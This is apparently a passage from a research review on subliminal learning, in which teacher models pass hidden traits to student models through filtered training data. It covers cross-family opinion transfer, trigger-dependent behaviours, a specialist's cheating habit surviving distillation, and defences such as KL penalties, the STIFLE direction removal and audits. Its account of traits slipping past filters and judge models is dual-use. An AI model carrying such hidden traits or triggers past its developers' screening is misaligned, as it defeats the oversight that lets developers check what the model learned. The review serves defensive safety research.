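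The prompt also matters. The rank-32 student, which was trained with Qwen's default system prompt, mentioned wolves only 13% of the time when tested without it.

The effect may not always be so fragile. The original GPT-4.1 experiments used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how it works. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, found transfer through many other kinds of data, including lists of names and news summaries, although they used only one model and one LoRA rank. Transfer was still erratic in their experiments, where a preference for whales passed almost completely through summaries but a preference for giraffes didn't pass at all.

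### Transfer between model families

*Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a post on LessWrong, describes traits passing to students whose base model differs from the teacher's. Gemma 3 12B answered ordinary requests in a way meant to express a love of Catholicism, the UK, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. The researchers removed answers that mentioned the target, using about a hundred search patterns for each target. They then told a judge model which target to look for, ran it three times on each remaining answer, and discarded the answer if any run found the slightest sign of the target.

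Qwen and OLMo students still began to name the target as their favorite leader, place or religion, unlike students trained on neutral data. Some students came to prefer something close to the target. Students trained on the Stalin data often chose Lenin, and those trained on the Catholic data chose Eastern Orthodoxy.

These near misses suggest that the students learned from the meaning of the text. For example, public transit kept coming up in the New York data as a recommended response to climate change. One commenter therefore preferred to call the effect "subtle generalization" and thought a good monitor would have a better chance of catching it. In a quick test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified three of the five targets when it knew about the experiment, but only one of those three when it didn't.

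In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues reported that opinions can pass from one model family to another through answers to ordinary test questions. They trained Llama teachers on survey questions so that each teacher sided with one of two groups, such as Democrats or Republicans. The teachers then answered 5,000 questions from each of three datasets: WinoGrande (common sense), MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (math). Small Llama, Qwen and OLMo students trained on the answers.

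To measure a student's opinions, the researchers counted the survey questions on which it sided with each group, $n_1$ and $n_2$, and compared students of opposite teachers:

$$\text{gap}=\left(\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}\right)_{\!\text{student of teacher 1}}-\left(\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}\right)_{\!\text{student of teacher 2}}.$$

If one student sides with Democrats on 55% of these questions and the other on 48%, the gap is 0.07. The gap was positive for every dataset, student model and pair of groups. It was also positive on survey questions the teachers hadn't trained on.

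A positive gap shows that the two students differ, but either one could be close to neutral. Part of the gap might come from a tendency to pick certain answer options, since the survey and WinoGrande both use numbered options. That can't be the whole explanation, because opinions also passed through GSM8K, where the teacher writes out its answer. The study doesn't establish why using a different base model didn't prevent the transfer here, when it did in the number experiments.

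### What reduces the transfer

Dubiński and colleagues trained a student with a different base model, Nemotron, on the letter-counting Qwen teacher's answers. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a student of an ordinary Qwen teacher. Nemotron could learn the task, because training it directly raised its score to 81%. Changing the base model therefore works very well at keeping arbitrary patterns in the data from passing to the student, but the experiments with sentiment and opinions show that it doesn't stop every trait.

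Having the teacher paraphrase the training data does little to stop its traits from passing to the student. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students trained on faithful paraphrases by a teacher biased toward dolphins became 19 percentage points more likely to name dolphins as their favorite animal. The increase was 18 points even when the text contradicted that preference. Yanagisawa and colleagues reworded the prompts instead and found that traits still passed in many cases. Neither experiment had an unrelated model reword the teacher's answers, which seems more likely to disrupt whatever pattern carries the trait.

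Yanagisawa and colleagues added a penalty on the student's KL divergence from the original model, which was strongest in the first epoch and then faded to zero. Averaged over five models, ordinary fine-tuning on number sequences raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.0 points, and the penalty cut this increase to 0.2. When the students were trained on math reasoning, the penalty cut the increase from 3.3 points to 0.9. They still improved in math by 22.2 points on average, compared with 23.0 without the penalty, though Llama's gain was 7.3 points smaller. Applying the penalty late in training worked less well.

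**Removing a direction.** Blank and colleagues' removal test works only if the developer already knows the trait. Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, doesn't need to know it. The developer has one teacher write several datasets for different tasks and trains a copy of the same base model on each. The trait should change every copy in much the same way, while the effect of each task varies. With $\bar\Delta$ as the average change in parameters and $S$ as the covariance of the changes across datasets, the estimated trait direction is

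$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}.$$

If the trait and the skills vary independently, this divides the average change in each direction by the variance of that change. Suppose three datasets change the trait by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and a skill by 1, 5 and 9. The skill has the larger average change, but dividing by the variance gives 150 for the trait and about 0.5 for the skill.

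In tests with animal preferences, removing the estimated direction eliminated the preference and barely reduced task performance. Amplifying the direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which reveals the trait. But the method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait. Egan and colleagues also didn't test behavior that depends on a trigger, such as the French answers.

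**Auditing with the model.** The model's own probabilities can reveal a trait that people and judge models miss. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for the system prompt that best helps the original model predict the data. Their method found prompts that named the hidden animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven standard prompt-search methods never did. It also found the trait in datasets that had not affected an ordinary student. When the researchers changed how such students trained, some of them acquired the trait, so one unaffected student doesn't prove that a dataset is clean. The method may miss traits that no short prompt can describe, such as the ability to predict a random network.

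Developers can examine the student instead of the data. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the trait of nearly every student from its parameters alone. Testing the student's behavior is simpler, but the tests have to include the situation that triggers the trait. Dubiński and colleagues' French-speaking students never answered in French when the prompt had no name or a male one, so an audit without female names would have missed the trait.

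### From owls to real pipelines

The experiments show that screening the content of training data doesn't guarantee a safe student. Anthropic also reported in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass safety screening. How often traits pass by accident in commercial training is much less certain. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that favorite animals are simple traits, and Cloud told Hasson that the effect isn't necessarily a reason for public concern. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably pass on misalignment.

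The results on cheating and hidden triggers make the concern more serious, but Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established that such transfer matters in production. Commercial datasets are larger and more varied than theirs. Some of their strongest results also depended on training only the attention layers, which developers rarely do.

Merging specialist models by on-policy distillation comes closest to the conditions in these experiments, because the teachers and the student usually share a base model. If one specialist has learned to cheat in its own domain, filtering the text may not keep the habit out of the merged model. But labs that train all of a model's parameters may see little transfer, as Nief et al. and Blank et al. did in much smaller models. None of these studies tested a merge at the scale of the labs' models.

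A developer who trains on another company's outputs usually has a different base model, so arbitrary patterns in the data are less of a risk than opinions and attitudes in ordinary text. Checking the teacher for unwanted traits before it generates data helps with both risks, but only for traits the developer thinks to test for.
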